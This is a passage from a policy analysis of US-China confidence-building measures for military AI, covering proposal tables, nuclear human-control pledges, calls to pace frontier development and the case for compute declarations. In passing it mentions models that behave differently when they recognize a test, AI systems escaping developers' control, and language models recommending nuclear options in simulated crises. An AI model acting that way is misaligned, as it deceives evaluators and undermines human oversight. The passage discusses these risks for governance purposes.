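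Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, returns to two measures from the 2021 list, human control of nuclear launch and an autonomous incidents agreement. He spent two years as a senior Pentagon official between the two publications. He adds that an incidents agreement would work best in peacetime, because outsiders can never be sure how autonomous a weapon is. He thinks the easiest new measures may be modern equivalents of the Permissive Action Links for nuclear weapons, since they would improve safety without improving capability, but he concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this for AI.

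At a Brookings event on October 6, 2026, speakers discussed what the first official exchange could achieve. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the two governments would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to build test environments that really contain a model and how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test. He hoped for an outcome "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

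### The ten columns again

The table below uses the same marks as the one for 2021 to 2023 (N for named, D for discussed). The Shanghai row is based on the organizers' summary, and the rows for MacCarthy and Schonander, Sisson and Jiang, and the Brookings event are based on press accounts. A dash in those rows is therefore weaker evidence that a measure was absent.

| Document | Hotline | Incident sharing | System cards or testing procedures | Evaluation sharing | Red-teaming or exercises | Content provenance | Compute declaration | Verification | Limit on use | Limit on development |
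|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | – | – | N | – | N | – | N | N | N | N |
| IDAIS, Venice, 2024 | – | N | N | – | – | – | D | N | N | N |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, 2025 | – | – | N | – | N | – | – | N | N | – |
| **Scientists' statements naming it (of 3)** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026 | – | – | N | N | N | – | – | – | – | – |
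| Horowitz, 2026 | – | D | – | – | – | – | – | D | N | D |
| Sisson and Jiang, 2026 | N | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | N | – |
| Brookings event, 2026 | N | N | N | N | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Confidence-building proposals naming it (of 4)** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The confidence-building proposals changed little. As in the four catalogs of 2021 to 2023, none of them includes verification between states, a compute declaration or a limit on development. All three measures appear in the scientists' statements, a second kind of document that emerged alongside the CBM lists. Those statements include neither a hotline nor the sharing of test sets.

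Some marks are debatable. The scientists in Beijing wanted more investment in red-teaming but didn't say that rivals should do it together, so they would get a D under a stricter count. The Beijing and Venice rows get an N for limits on use because the rules proposed there would also stop companies from releasing a dangerous model. The scientists in Venice treated declarations of training runs as something states would one day need to check, but didn't propose them. Speakers who rejected "binding" restraints in general get no mark, because they had no particular limit in mind.

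Content provenance has disappeared from both halves of the table, probably because it was already moving into domestic law in the EU and China.

The counts also overstate how many people agree, because the seven rows represent something closer to three opinions. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all three scientists' statements. Of the others, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote for a Brookings publication, Sisson and Chan work at Brookings, and Horowitz repeats his own earlier list.

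Trager's case is the most informative because he co-wrote the 2023 workshop proceedings, whose list omits verification, and signed all three statements, which include it. This suggests that whether a document includes verification depends more on the kind of document it is than on what its author knows or believes.

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* offers a framework in which the two kinds could fit together. It distinguishes governance regimes, which aim to make AI-powered military crises less likely, from preparedness regimes, which aim to reduce the harm if one happens. Its possible governance tools include mutual statements, confidence-building measures and binding agreements.

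### The limits that governments accepted

The few limits governments have accepted all apply to how AI is used. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In a footnote, Horowitz lists France, Britain, China and the United States, but not Russia, as states that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

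He argues that a state's attitude depends mainly on how sure it is that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. A confident state gains little from automating its response, so it has no reason to risk a malfunction. A vulnerable one, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may think an automatic system is worth the danger. Autocrats have another motive, because fewer people between the leader and the weapons means fewer who could disobey. The states most tempted to automate are therefore the least likely to promise human control, though their promises would change the most.

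AI can still influence a decision when a human is in charge. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future Petrov might defer to a system with a better reputation. Such a system would also have learned from simulated data, since there are no records of real nuclear attacks to train it on.

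Lonergan (2026) gives more recent evidence in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published in War on the Rocks. Some language models, including one from DeepSeek, recommended nuclear options fairly readily in simulated crises. In the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran, the United States and China came close to war, in Lonergan's account, over a false intelligence report that AI had produced.

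The evidence for the second limit, which dates from November 2026, is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account. After the Shenzhen summit, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. His wording varied within one interview, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

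These versions would permit different things. If a commander orders a swarm of drones into a disputed strait and the drones then choose their own targets, the operation satisfies the last version because a human launched it, but violates the first because machines decided whom to attack. Xi's reported words are even more general. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, which cites Xinhua, he said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control.

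Jiang had warned of this problem two months earlier, when he asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, the two governments could use the same phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

Neither promise includes a way to verify it. A rival cannot see whether an officer studied a recommendation for ten minutes or approved it in two seconds. But each government loses little if the other cheats, as with the nuclear pledges in the early lists.

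### Calls for a slower pace, and the objections

In 2026 some of the calls to slow development came from inside the industry. A letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

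Evaluators inside a company could check its account of how it trains and tests its models. That would help its own government, and possibly its competitors. Beijing would benefit only if it trusted the evaluators and received their findings, and an American company's promise does not ensure that. Coordination between companies would also leave out any developer, in either country, that chose not to join.

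The Trump administration has publicly objected to restraints on AI in general. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. In Shenzhen, he told other leaders that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation that would control or stifle what he calls super intelligence, although he also said the technology has some negative aspects that call for great care. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

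According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily, the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmarks by about 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September. A country that is 3 percent ahead could lose its lead in a short pause if the other side cheated. But it also has less to protect than a country that is far ahead, so the same figures could support a mutual limit if both sides could check it.

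Chinese officials argue that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and they regard many American technology controls as attempts to preserve dominance. They are more open to the idea of control in general. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects official statements, including a call to ensure that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments" and Premier Li Qiang's call for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". MIRI wants an international halt to the race for superintelligence and chose the quotations to show that China might agree, so they are probably the most encouraging ones it could find.

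The Chinese objection would apply fully to a cap that left China permanently behind or that American export controls enforced, and less to a limit that bound both countries equally. But China would probably want access to American chips in exchange for accepting limits, and Washington was tightening its chip restrictions the same week Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### Whether to add limits to the list

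People who would keep limits out of the talks think the easier measures are fragile. Lonergan argues that great powers have little interest in arms control after New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. She thinks AI makes arms control even harder because cheating is difficult to detect, governments dislike disclosing what their systems can do, and nobody knows how large the military advantage will be. At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework. He thought the United States and China saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations.

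Domestic politics is another reason. According to Lawfare, governments increasingly turn to non-binding measures because treaties and bans have become politically difficult, and in the United States non-binding measures do not need congressional approval. Chan adds that official talks depend on a "green light from the top in China". If the first agenda included a training cap, either leader might refuse to approve any of it, including the hotline.

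Even the mild measures worry some officials. Horowitz notes that openness can reveal capabilities or help a rival make its weapons more reliable. He expects the United States to be especially cautious because it fears that China will overtake it. A government that is nervous about sharing test procedures is unlikely to be more comfortable with foreign inspectors.

The easier measures may not achieve much by themselves. Lonergan, who favors them, acknowledges that states can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information on its armed forces that the Vienna Document requires. Lonergan also warns that negotiating can become an end in itself. A hotline cannot prevent a company from building a system that escapes its control, the danger that most concerns the scientists in the international dialogues.

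Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* contrasts trust based on unproven goodwill with mechanisms that make deception harder and riskier. She wants scientists in several countries to work out how to run independent checks without exposing a model's weights or trade secrets. This is an argument for adding verification even before anyone agrees on a limit to enforce.

A short calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let *E* be the value of the easier measures and *M* the value of an added limit. Let *a* be the chance that governments accept the easier measures alone, and *b* the chance that they accept everything together. The longer list is the better choice only if

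*b* × (*E* + *M*) > *a* × *E*, or equivalently *M* / *E* > *a* / *b* − 1.

In an invented example, adding the limit cuts the chance of acceptance from 80 to 40 percent. The limit is then worth adding only if it is worth more than all the easier measures combined. If the chance falls to 10 percent, the limit has to be worth more than seven times as much as those measures. Someone who expects a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI may well value it that highly, while someone who mainly fears a misunderstanding at sea will not. Two people could therefore agree on the chances of acceptance and still disagree about including the limit, because they fear different things.

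The fear that any limit will reduce support for the easier measures seems exaggerated for limits on use, because in practice governments can adopt some measures on a list without accepting all of them. In 2026 the two governments took up an incident channel, a dialogue and, on Bessent's account, a limit on military use, and left the rest. The limit on use did not prevent them from agreeing on the other two. Delegates UNIDIR surveyed in 2024 also rated a limit on particular uses as moderately acceptable, though less so than many alternatives.

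The fear is more justified for limits on development, which neither government has accepted and both have given reasons for resisting. Putting such a limit on the agenda of a first meeting could do real damage, even if listing it in a think-tank catalog would not. The arms-control label may be a smaller obstacle in Beijing, where the foreign ministry's arms-control department already handles AI, than in Washington, where no single office does.

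Compute declarations are better candidates for the next list than a cap. They limit nothing, so they avoid Trump's objection to restraint, and they could apply equally to both countries. They would also begin to supply the data that Lewis says negotiators lack. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists asked each government to register large training runs within its borders. Exchanging even rough totals from these registers would be the kind of information measure that states have used since Helsinki. The declarations would still reveal something about each country's capacity, and without inspections a rival would have to take them partly on trust.
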